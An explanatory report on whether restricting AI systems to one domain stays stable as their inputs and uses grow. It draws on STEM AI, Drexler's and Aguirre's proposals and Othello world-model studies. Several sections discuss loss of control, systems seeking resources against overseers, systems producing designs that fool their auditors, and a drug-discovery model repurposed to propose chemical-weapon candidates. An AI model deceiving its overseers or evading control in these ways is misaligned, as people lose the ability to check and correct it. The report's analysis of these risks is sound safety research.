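# Does restricting an AI system to one domain stay stable as its inputs and uses grow?

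## What it means to restrict an AI system to one domain

A domain restriction is any measure meant to keep an AI system to one subject or task. A program that can only play chess has one built in, and a bank adds one when it forbids its chatbot to discuss anything but banking. Companies mostly do this to save money, improve reliability or limit legal risk. Some AI safety researchers have proposed it to prevent serious harm, because a system that lacks the knowledge or reach to cause such harm should be safe even if something else about it goes wrong. This protection lasts only as long as the restriction does, and owners usually modify systems that already work.

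A supermarket chain might build a system to predict demand. Every night the system receives each store's sales records, with prices and dates, and produces one number per product, the units that customers will probably buy the next day. An employee reviews the numbers and places the orders. At this stage the system seems harmless. The chain then starts improving it. Engineers connect a news feed because heatwaves and rail strikes affect sales, and they add customers' emails because these can hint at what people will want next week. The employee accepts the forecast nineteen times out of twenty, and after a year the chain lets the system order from suppliers directly. The system now reads the news, reads private messages and spends money, although nobody proposed building a system that does all three.

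The chain is invented, but real grocers have taken some of the same steps. According to Food Trade News' *The Real AI Story in Grocery Is Happening in Forecasting* (2026), Walmart links its demand forecasts directly to stock and pricing signals, and Kroger feeds data from its loyalty programme into its own system. Food & Beverage Outlook's *Delhaize Boosts Grocery Forecast Accuracy with SymphonyAI Replenishment Platform* reports that forecasting software at the Delhaize chain now generates daily order proposals for stores and distribution centres, replacing a more manual process.

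### What a model learns and what it receives

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building general superhuman AI, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes an ordinary program, which is a list of instructions, from an AI system, which learns from data how to perform a task. Nearly all current AI systems do this with a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training is the process that sets the weights. The supermarket's network receives Monday's records and outputs a guess for Tuesday. A formula scores the guess against what the tills recorded, and an algorithm works out which small changes to the weights would have improved the score and makes them. After a huge number of these rounds, the guesses are good. The finished network is called the model, and its weights store what it has learned.

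Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a general model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. The earlier stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that pre-training produced. It may make the model much better at radiology. Some older abilities may fade, but the ordinary procedure is not designed to remove them.

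Context is the text and other material that a model receives while it runs, as opposed to what it learned in training. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) lists user requests, documents, tool results and stored memory among the context sources of an agent, which is a system that takes actions such as editing files or calling other services. If the chain puts tonight's headlines into its model's context, the forecast may change even though the model's weights do not. Choosing the training data carefully therefore doesn't give the chain control over what a customer's email adds to the context.

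A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. Training a model to predict text is a good way to make one. As Aguirre points out, a large body of text contains the products of many kinds of work, and a model has to learn something about each kind to predict the text well. A specialist model is trained, or cut down, to do one kind of task.

A general-purpose model restricted to one domain can look identical from the outside to a model that can only work in that domain. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a health service that offers a chatbot for health advice and wants it to respond on nothing else, partly because outsiders could otherwise use it for their own purposes at the service's expense. The model behind such a product can often also write code or discuss Roman law, and the restriction lies in what the product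 lets through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classifies a system as general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model, so a chatbot built on one counts as general-purpose even if it discusses only groceries.

A specialist model has far fewer abilities outside its domain for a restriction to let through. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for single-domain models, calls their inability to handle outside questions a "deliberate and desirable limitation", since general models tend to produce an answer however unreliable it is. That seems right about what a specialist knows, but a specialist can also produce unreliable answers to outside inputs. If the original sales forecaster is given a column of chess moves in the right format, it will still return a forecast of yoghurt sales.

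Models built for only one domain are also rarer than product names suggest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that companies making a model for one domain typically fine-tune a general model instead of training a new one from scratch. The boundary of a domain is also partly a matter of convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many classes of biological molecule, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Other writers use AlphaFold 3's predecessor as a standard example of a narrow system.

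### Four places to put a restriction

The supermarket's first forecaster was confined in four separate ways, and the chain could have kept or dropped each of them independently.

A training restriction limits the data a model learns from. The chain trained its first model on sales records alone, so the model learned no language or chemistry, and nothing about strikes except their effect on sales. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this approach and a variant called distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, here only on the task they want. Training restrictions look like the hardest kind to undo, because undoing them takes new data and new training. But a model trained on sales figures can't interpret the headlines in a news feed, so the engineers will probably replace it with a general-purpose model that can. This removes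 the training restriction, though the engineers think of it as adding an input.

An input restriction limits what a system can read while it runs. The first forecaster, for example, was connected only to the sales database. The restriction is convenient because it works with any model, but adding a single new connection ends it.

An action restriction limits what a system may answer or do. At first the forecaster could only output numbers. When it was later allowed to place orders, the chain could still have capped each order or fixed the list of suppliers. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish limits on affordances from limits on permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account. Permissions are its authorisations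 to use them, such as a rule that it may write only to suppliers. An owner who gives a system internet access to widen its inputs may also widen its actions, since a system that can open a web page can often fill in the form on it.

A use restriction is a rule, contract or law that limits what people may use a system for. The chain's software licence might cover only forecasting, and its privacy notice might promise that staff read customers' messages only to deal with complaints. Such a rule doesn't change the software and depends on people following it. The European Union's AI Act relies on this kind of limit. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the intended use specified by the provider is central to the assessment of a high-risk system, and that changing it can trigger a "substantial modification". The paper also distinguishes a system's core technical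 operation from its practical use and from its role in society. If a store manager starts using the demand forecast to decide whose shifts to cancel, the use has changed, even though the software still predicts yoghurt sales as before.

### The safety argument

A safety case is a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Lee, Zhu and colleagues trace the practice to fields such as aviation and nuclear power in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). For a system confined to one domain, the safety case depends mainly on three premises.

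1. Serious harm needs certain abilities: modelling people, planning across domains and acting widely.
2. The restricted system lacks them.
3. It will go on lacking them.

If all three hold, the system will not cause serious harm, even if its training went wrong in some way that nobody has noticed.

Proponents are mostly concerned about loss of control, in which an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that bear on this, including theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), persuasion, deception, evading oversight, and carrying out plans despite obstacles. The first forecaster had none of these. Michaud and colleagues note more generally that operating autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*,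 a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the document still rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because its generality is low.

That rating covers one kind of risk. The same car can run someone over, and a fleet of cars with a shared fault can run over many people. The harm a system can do also depends on how much relies on it. If one forecasting system placed the orders for every food shop in a country, an ordinary error could empty the shelves, even if the system didn't model people at all. Stix and colleagues compared the main definitions of loss of control and found that researchers have not agreed on which abilities it requires, or at what level. *Superintelligent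 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that several narrow systems might collude. The premise about abilities is therefore best read as a claim about harms that spread well beyond the system's own domain, and even for those harms it is only a reasonable working assumption.

The claim that the system lacks the abilities is harder to check than it looks, because a list of a model's inputs does not settle what the model represents. The relevant idea is a world model, an internal representation of the process that produces the data a system sees. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give it a testable definition. Call the state of the world w. An observation process α turns w into the data that the network receives, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns those data into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there are two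 simple functions, g and φ, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here φ is a simplified description of the world, and g recovers that description from the network's internal activity. g must be simple, because a complicated enough function could construct the description itself instead of reading it from the network. Li and colleagues call the world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can recover the description directly from the raw data. Their definition requires only that the network represent the current state of things, not that it be able to simulate what would happen if someone acted.

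In the supermarket example, w is the town and its shoppers, and α is the tills. Let φ(w) be whether most households have just been paid. Nobody gave the forecaster that fact. If a simple function can recover it from the network's activity, but not directly from the sales records, then the network has learned a small model of the customers' lives. This is far from theory of mind, but it means that "we only gave it sales data" describes the restriction on training and doesn't tell us what the model learned from the data.

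### Whether the lack lasts

The safety argument assumes that the system will continue to lack certain abilities, and this report asks whether that assumption holds. A restriction is *stable* if it still excludes what its makers meant it to exclude after the system's inputs and uses have grown. Growth alone does not make a restriction unstable. The chain could add weather readings and school holidays to its first forecaster, and the system would still be unable to hold a conversation or spend money. If nobody has extended a system, the fact that its restriction still holds is weak evidence of stability. An owner may also lift a restriction openly after a review, which may be sensible, but the old safety argument then no longer applies and the owner needs a new one for the wider system.

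This problem was more manageable in older branches of engineering. As Lee and colleagues describe, once a design had been shown to meet fixed requirements, its safety justification largely held until the next design change. An AI system's risks can change when the model is fine-tuned, when the software around it changes, or when the system is used in a new setting. They can also change without any decision by the application's owner, because many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice.

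Two pressures make it harder to keep an AI system restricted to one domain. Broad knowledge can help a system predict what people will buy, since almost anything that happens to them may affect their purchases. Owners also add data and uses because they expect each addition to save money or work.

*Transfer* is a change in ability or behaviour in one domain caused by training in another. It would occur, for example, if fine-tuning on grocery orders made a model better at negotiating or more inclined to deceive. This would defeat a domain restriction without any new input or permission. Transfer is easy to confuse with the pressure from prediction, but an accurate forecaster can become broader without transfer if its owner supplies broader data.

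The pressure from owners produces *scope creep*, the gradual spread of a system to data or purposes it was not introduced for. Legal scholars usually call this "function creep". Koops, who has written on the concept, notes that writers seldom define it because everyone takes it to mean a gradual expansion beyond a system's original purpose. In defining it, Koops stresses that the change is imperceptible and therefore open to challenge. An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that this treats creep as an exception. It argues that the possibility of new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and that owners should expect repurposing from the start.

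An AI system's scope can widen without anyone deciding to widen it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways agents fail their users, calls this "overextension of delegated authority", in which a permission a user gave for one purpose gradually comes to cover broader activities. For example, a supermarket system's authority to reorder milk might, some months later, include switching dairies. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push towards broader affordances and permissions in general, and they recommend that owners reassess the limits at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes.

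## Proposals to build AI that knows science but not people

Several AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that excel at science and engineering but have little or no knowledge of people. They assume that the worst harms require an understanding of people. A system without that understanding should have difficulty deceiving or manipulating anyone, but it might still design drugs and prove theorems. The proposals concern systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, and nobody appears to have built one in full, so the case for and against them rests mostly on argument.

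### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the simplest version, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which reveal what a network represents internally, to check that the model doesn't represent anything else. This check is needed because the training data alone doesn't show what a model has learned.

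Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges every proposal on four points. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training will produce a model that pursues this objective, since a model may instead learn another goal that happened to score well. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for.

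STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment. Computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any hard problem, so a system that solved physics problems as well as possible would have reasons to seek both. These convergent instrumental goals could set the system against people even if its objective never mentioned them. Hubinger hopes that inner alignment will keep the system safe instead, because a model that never considers anything outside its subjects may never arrive at the behaviour that would best satisfy its objective.

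But a model that reasons only about scientific problems could still create other models that might reason about anything. If an engineer asks a STEM AI for a better way to balance a power grid, a good answer might be a learning program. Once that program runs on real data, it will start to learn when people cook, sleep and go on holiday. An inspection of the original model would have found nothing wrong. Hubinger notes that any inner alignment scheme has trouble extending its safety guarantee to models that the original model creates, and considers this problem especially serious for STEM AI. That seems right, because the guarantee for STEM AI depends entirely on limiting what the original model reasons about.

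Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or they could allow only myopic searches, which score an output against a fixed standard and ignore its later effects. Leaving out knowledge of people might make either condition easier to enforce, because a system that models agents is more likely to become one. Developers would still need transparency tools good enough to verify the condition. Six years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes it as unclear how much practical value the main family of these tools adds.

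Confining an AI to science could make it less competitive by severely limiting its uses, although Hubinger points out that problems such as protein folding might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. A bigger drawback, which none of the other eleven proposals shares, is that a STEM AI can't help with alignment research. Making an AI system do what people want requires thinking about people, and a STEM AI's safety depends on never doing that. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful AI without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. Hubinger suggests using it for work that could help indirectly, such as emulating a whole brain in software, but doubts whether this would be possible or useful. It would also be hard to reconcile with the restriction, since a brain emulation is a very detailed model of a person.

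### Reasons for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which Hubinger cites for the fuller argument, defines a human model as any learned model of what people prefer, approve of or do. Its main argument is that human models can make a system's work harder to check. For example, an AI system might design the transit network for a new city, and planners might first test the system on invented cities. If the designs look good and the system knows about transport but nothing about people, the planners have decent evidence that the designs are good. If the system has also learned what people approve of, it may have found designs that win approval, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, so that a higher mark reveals less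 about what the student knows.

Leaving out models of humans doesn't remove this problem. When planners reject designs that look wrong and then adjust the system, they are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker because it acts only during an audit, whereas a system that models humans can optimise for approval all the time.

Their other main argument is about software mistakes. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a system meant to solve puzzles becomes bad at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences might work to frustrate them. A good model of psychology would also help a faulty system predict which loopholes its overseers will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant add the more speculative worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

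Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how to specify a useful task without any reference to what people want. Even tasks that look independent of people carry information about them. A transit network is designed for passengers, and a collection of puzzles contains clues about its designer. The supermarket forecaster similarly picked up facts about households from sales figures. STEM AI could learn a lot about people from scientific papers, because scientists write for other people and their papers are full of credit, persuasion and disagreement. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. This suggests that a serious attempt would have to give up most of the scientific literature.

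The restriction might also remove a safeguard. People may want to supervise how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and a system trained under that supervision is likely to learn about its supervisors. Keeping it ignorant of people might then mean supervising it less. It is hard to say whether that loss would outweigh the restriction's benefit.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should choose early. This advice conflicts with how owners extend systems. A company that starts with a science-only model and later connects it to staff emails ends up with a system that models people somewhat, though nobody has worked to make it model them well.

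Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a related restriction on the system's thinking instead of its training data. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines a behaviorist genie as one that models minds only in ways its designers have approved. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. The restriction covers AI minds as well as human ones, including to some degree the system's own. Such a genie could still be excellent with materials and machines. The hoped-for benefits include preventing it from manipulating its programmers and making self-improvement harder.

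A permanent version would need a class of human models that is clearly safe, and a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model anything people have partly affected, which on Earth covers a great deal. Arbital considers having human monitors approve each new subject, but notes that this would take sustained vigilance, especially if the system asked to open a new area of human modelling once per second. A sceptical commenter on the entry objects that people would hardly accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety's sake, and that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is already badly wrong with it. I think the second point is a strong objection to relying on ignorance alone, but it doesn't show that ignorance is worthless as an extra layer of safety.

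### Limiting breadth instead of subject matter

Aguirre also wants to keep the most dangerous combination of abilities out of any one system, but doesn't single out knowledge of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes its distinction between autonomy, generality and intelligence from Aguirre's essay. Aguirre is least worried about systems with only one of these properties, such as an auction-bidding bot, a small language model or AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Systems with two need serious effort to manage. Aguirre would prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, and would encourage "Tool AI" that doesn't combine all three at that level. Aguirre accepts that tools can still hurt people, but compares them to a chainsaw and the prohibited systems to a pet tiger.

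Unlike the STEM AI proposal, the scheme could allow a broad system that knows a lot about people, provided it only answers questions and isn't superhuman. A STEM AI is also less narrow than its name suggests. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but a system that could solve hard problems in every science and branch of engineering would have high intelligence and a fair amount of generality, so its safety would depend heavily on low autonomy.

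Aguirre concedes in a note that staying outside the overlap is harder than it sounds, because pushing any one property very hard tends to raise the others. For example, it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This threatens stability because an owner who intends only to improve a system at its existing job may also raise its other properties. The essay's legal proposals would at least give owners a reason not to broaden a narrow system. Developers would face strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for systems that combine all three properties, but could escape it by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. An owner who broadened a narrow system would risk losing that protection.

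### Drexler's two positions

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has defended restrictions on both the knowledge and the tasks of AI systems. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler 2015) assumes that AI systems can already build better AI systems, that nobody understands their contents, and that companies will use them regardless. It proposes separating a system's ability to learn from what it has learned, then controlling what it has learned.

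The method begins by using a powerful system to rewrite itself in the smallest form that can still learn well:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI

The first entry in the brackets is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites. The metric rewards a result that passes a range of learning tests and has the shortest possible description. Facts lengthen the description, and a good learner can acquire them later, so the rewriting should discard them. Developers then teach each copy of the nearly empty learner one specialty, using material they have checked. Drexler calls this control of inputs "knowledge metering". After each task the developers can reset the system to a saved state, so it doesn't accumulate information from the problems people give it.

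Some of this ignorance would probably last, because much knowledge is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise and can't be worked out from general principles. No system, however clever, can derive the vocabulary of Chinese from mathematics. But Drexler admits that it is sometimes very hard to judge how much a system could infer, especially from samples of informal knowledge about the world. It may learn much more from a few ordinary documents than its developers realise.

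A restriction to one domain can also fail as a system grows. A narrow specialist solves only part of most problems, so Drexler expects people to connect several. Drexler's report sketches an engineering system in which one component talks with the user, another turns the conversation into a formal specification, and others generate and test designs. Only the conversational component needs much language, while the design components receive and return physical descriptions. This arrangement keeps each component's knowledge separate, but Drexler accepts that specialists connected in other ways could form a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. The restriction on the whole system could therefore fail even if each component passed its own inspection.

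By 2019 the emphasis had moved from limiting a system's knowledge to limiting its task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) still regards limits on knowledge as useful in some cases, but argues that a system can know a great deal and remain safe if its task is narrow. His main example is machine translation. To translate anything as well as a person does, a system needs to understand human motives, sport, jokes and chemistry, so developers have strong incentives to broaden its knowledge. Even with that knowledge, its task is still to turn text in one language into text in another.

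Drexler supports this with the example of Google's translation systems. Engineers trained one network on 12 language pairs, and researchers found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar internal activity. The network had apparently learned something about meaning in general, but the training data and scoring kept it translating, without a formal definition of translation or a list of things the system must not do. Drexler thinks many other tasks could follow this pattern, but leaves open how many. He also warns that the same broad understanding would be very dangerous in an autonomous corporation that pursued profit without limits.

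The two positions fail under different kinds of growth. A new data source can make a system unsafe if its safety depends on ignorance, whereas a system kept safe by a narrow task can take in new data freely but may become unsafe when it is given a new use. The translation example is also weaker than it looked in 2019. Drexler describes a translator as a function from text to text, but that description also fits a chatbot that writes computer viruses. The form of the output barely limits what a system can do, so the limits have to come from training and from the people who run it.

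Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, after large language models had spread, and conceded part of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology was providing many of them. He took this as support for the view that general abilities can serve focused roles, with fine-tuning and instructions keeping a model to its task in a way he called "flawed, but bounded". He also thought that general agents now looked easier to build than he had supposed, and that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could easily imitate a dangerous one. Models with broad knowledge had turned out to be easy to redirect, which makes them useful to their owners but also makes a restriction to one task easier to undo.

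### Whether confined systems can compete

A restriction that makes a system much worse at its job is unlikely to last, because the owner will replace the system. Mathematics is a good test because it seems to require less knowledge of people than any other subject.

In 2024, specialized AI systems were ahead of general-purpose ones in competition mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles geometry, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. DeepMind used versions of Gemini, its general-purpose model, to help build both systems, so neither was purely mathematical in origin. A year later, general-purpose models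 from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

The lead has since grown on harder problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest tier had 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, solved six of them (13%). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On a revised version of the tier, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a rival general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 87.8%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems Epoch had withheld (55%) than on the others (25%). Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs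 of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

These results don't prove that breadth made the general models better, because developers have put far more money and computing power into them, and the 2024 specialists were never tested on the FrontierMath problems. Researchers have begun to directly test the separate question of whether a narrow skill needs broad training data. But an owner can choose the better system without knowing why it is better, so a mathematics group that had a specialist prover in 2024 now has a strong reason to switch to a model like Astra. The group would then also have a system that can browse the web, fill in forms, draft legal documents, and find and exploit unknown software flaws. OpenAI rates Astra's abilities in that last area as "Critical", though the released version refuses the more advanced requests.

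AlphaFold is the best evidence on the other side. DeepMind trained it on protein sequences and laboratory-measured structures, and a public database now holds more than 200 million of its predicted structures. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre estimates that training it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses AlphaFold as an example of a highly capable system that is easy to control.

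The difference from mathematics probably lies in the data. People have written down a vast amount of mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, which a model trained on text can learn from. Very little text explains how a particular chain of amino acids will fold, and the relevant evidence is in specialised databases. AlphaFold also answers one fixed question, and scientists can check its answers against experiments. A specialised model seems most likely to remain in use where the evidence is mostly outside ordinary text and the question is fixed and checkable. This favours separate scientific tools over the single broad STEM AI that Hubinger describes.

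### Whether science is harmless without people

The safety argument for STEM AI mainly addresses the risk that the system acts against its overseers. Restricting the system to STEM offers much less protection against a person who uses it to do harm, because that person supplies the intention, the understanding of other people and the access to the world, and needs only technical help.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, shows how small a change can turn a scientific AI system towards harmful uses. The researchers worked at a company that used AI to search for new medicines, and their software normally avoided compounds it predicted to be poisonous. For a conference on the misuse of science, they set it to favour such compounds instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons.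 The researchers made none of them, and a proposed molecule is a long way from a usable weapon. But the software proposed them while staying within chemistry, with no model of people and no ability to act.

The training restriction was therefore stable, but it did nothing to prevent the misuse. The purpose had changed, and only a restriction on actions or use could have addressed that. Aguirre makes an exception for such cases, suggesting that an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Computer security raises the same difficulty, since finding a flaw in a program is an engineering problem that a STEM AI might be very good at.

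Developers could narrow the training data further by leaving out the most dangerous parts of biology and chemistry. Some have done this for a language model by filtering out biological text. It is harder for a system that designs medicines, because the system needs to recognise poisonous compounds to avoid them. Urbina and colleagues used that same knowledge to find such compounds.

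## Game engines and orbit predictors trained on one closed task

People have used systems with a much smaller domain than STEM AI for decades. A chess engine takes in a position (the arrangement of the pieces plus a few facts such as whose turn it is) and outputs a move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Stockfish, another engine, is now far stronger than any human player. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, and beat the Stockfish of the time in a match.

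None of this progress gave an engine any ability outside chess. AlphaZero's training method also produced strong players of Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

### Why stronger chess engines stay narrow

A chess position already contains everything that determines the best move, because the game has no hidden information and no element of chance. Let V(s) be the result of perfect play from position s for the player whose turn it is: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then

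V(s) = max over legal moves m of −V(position after m).

The right-hand side refers only to other chess positions. A news feed would not help an engine find the best move, so developers have no reason to connect one. They have made engines stronger with faster hardware, better search and better evaluation of positions. They can also generate as much training data as they like by having engines play each other, whereas a supermarket can't generate realistic customer data this way.

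The uses of engines have grown more than their inputs. Chess websites use them to point out mistakes and to help detect cheating. A false accusation can ruin a player's reputation, but the engine still only rates moves. This history is good evidence that a system doesn't become broader just by getting stronger. It is weaker evidence about what happens when owners add new kinds of data, since hardly anyone has had a reason to try that with an engine.

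### A picture of the board learned from move lists

Developers usually give game engines the board layout and the rules, so engines don't show what a model would learn on its own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) supplied neither in *Emergent World Representations*, where they trained a small network of the kind used for language models to continue lists of Othello moves. Othello is played on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received the 60 playable squares as 60 arbitrary symbols, with no indication that the symbols stood for places or that discs could change colour.

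After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

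The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the network's internal activity and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, whereas the same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network. But a probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity in the middle of a game until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well on boards that legal play could never produce, so the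 network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

The definition of a world model given earlier requires a simple function, but the 2022 probes were fairly complicated, and linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained to detect whose disc it is reached 99.6% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

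The network's internal picture of the board explains only part of its play. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. Most empty squares are legal by then, so a shortcut may be enough. The picture of the board also seems to depend on the need to prepare for later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that the network represented the board much less well when its training gave no credit to early computation that only helps with later predictions. However, this myopic version also predicted moves less accurately.

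As with the supermarket's sales data, the network had learned far more than a list of its inputs would suggest, but everything the researchers found in it concerned Othello. Random legal moves contain no information about anything else, so no amount of training on them could teach the network psychology or chemistry.

### Predicting human moves instead of good ones

Games between people are a less closed source of data, because a model has to learn something about how experts choose in order to predict their moves. When Li and colleagues trained a second Othello network on championship games, its predictions depended on many squares that were irrelevant to whether a move was legal.

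*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduces Maia, a chess model that adapts AlphaZero's kind of network to predict the move a person will actually play, including mistakes. Maia can match human moves much more closely than ordinary engines do, and its developers can tune it to a chosen skill level. The original Maia was a set of models for different ratings, and each became much less accurate outside its own range. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. It predicted moves better than the original models built for ratings of 1100 and 1900 in almost every pairing of player strengths.

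The player's rating helps because the position alone no longer determines the answer. A grandmaster may notice that the queen is in danger when a beginner in the same position does not. A player's remaining time, past games and tiredness might help too. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement from a method that, unlike Maia, explicitly models how players think.

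Maia is still confined to chess, and its only information about people is their moves. But an owner who wanted to improve Maia would have a reason to collect personal data, while the owner of Stockfish would not. Both systems have the same board, rules and form of output, so describing the domain as "chess" leaves out the difference that matters most for stability. The same pressure applies on a far larger scale to systems that forecast world events.

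### Good predictions from an incomplete map

A model trained on a closed process can learn only what that process contains, and it may learn much less. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes between taxi pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The networks never received the underlying map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks through the city.

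All three networks almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97% of the routes from the one trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. The researchers argue that such scores can be misleading. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so more than 99% of the moves made by a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will be legal.

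They therefore designed two stricter tests. In the first, if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with the right map should accept the same continuations for both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-walk network 0.50. In the second, a network should recognise which continuations are possible from one place but not from another. The random-walk network found essentially all of these differences, but the shortest-route network found only 20% of them. When they replaced 1% of the turns with random legal detours, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10% of the turns, it fell to 8%.

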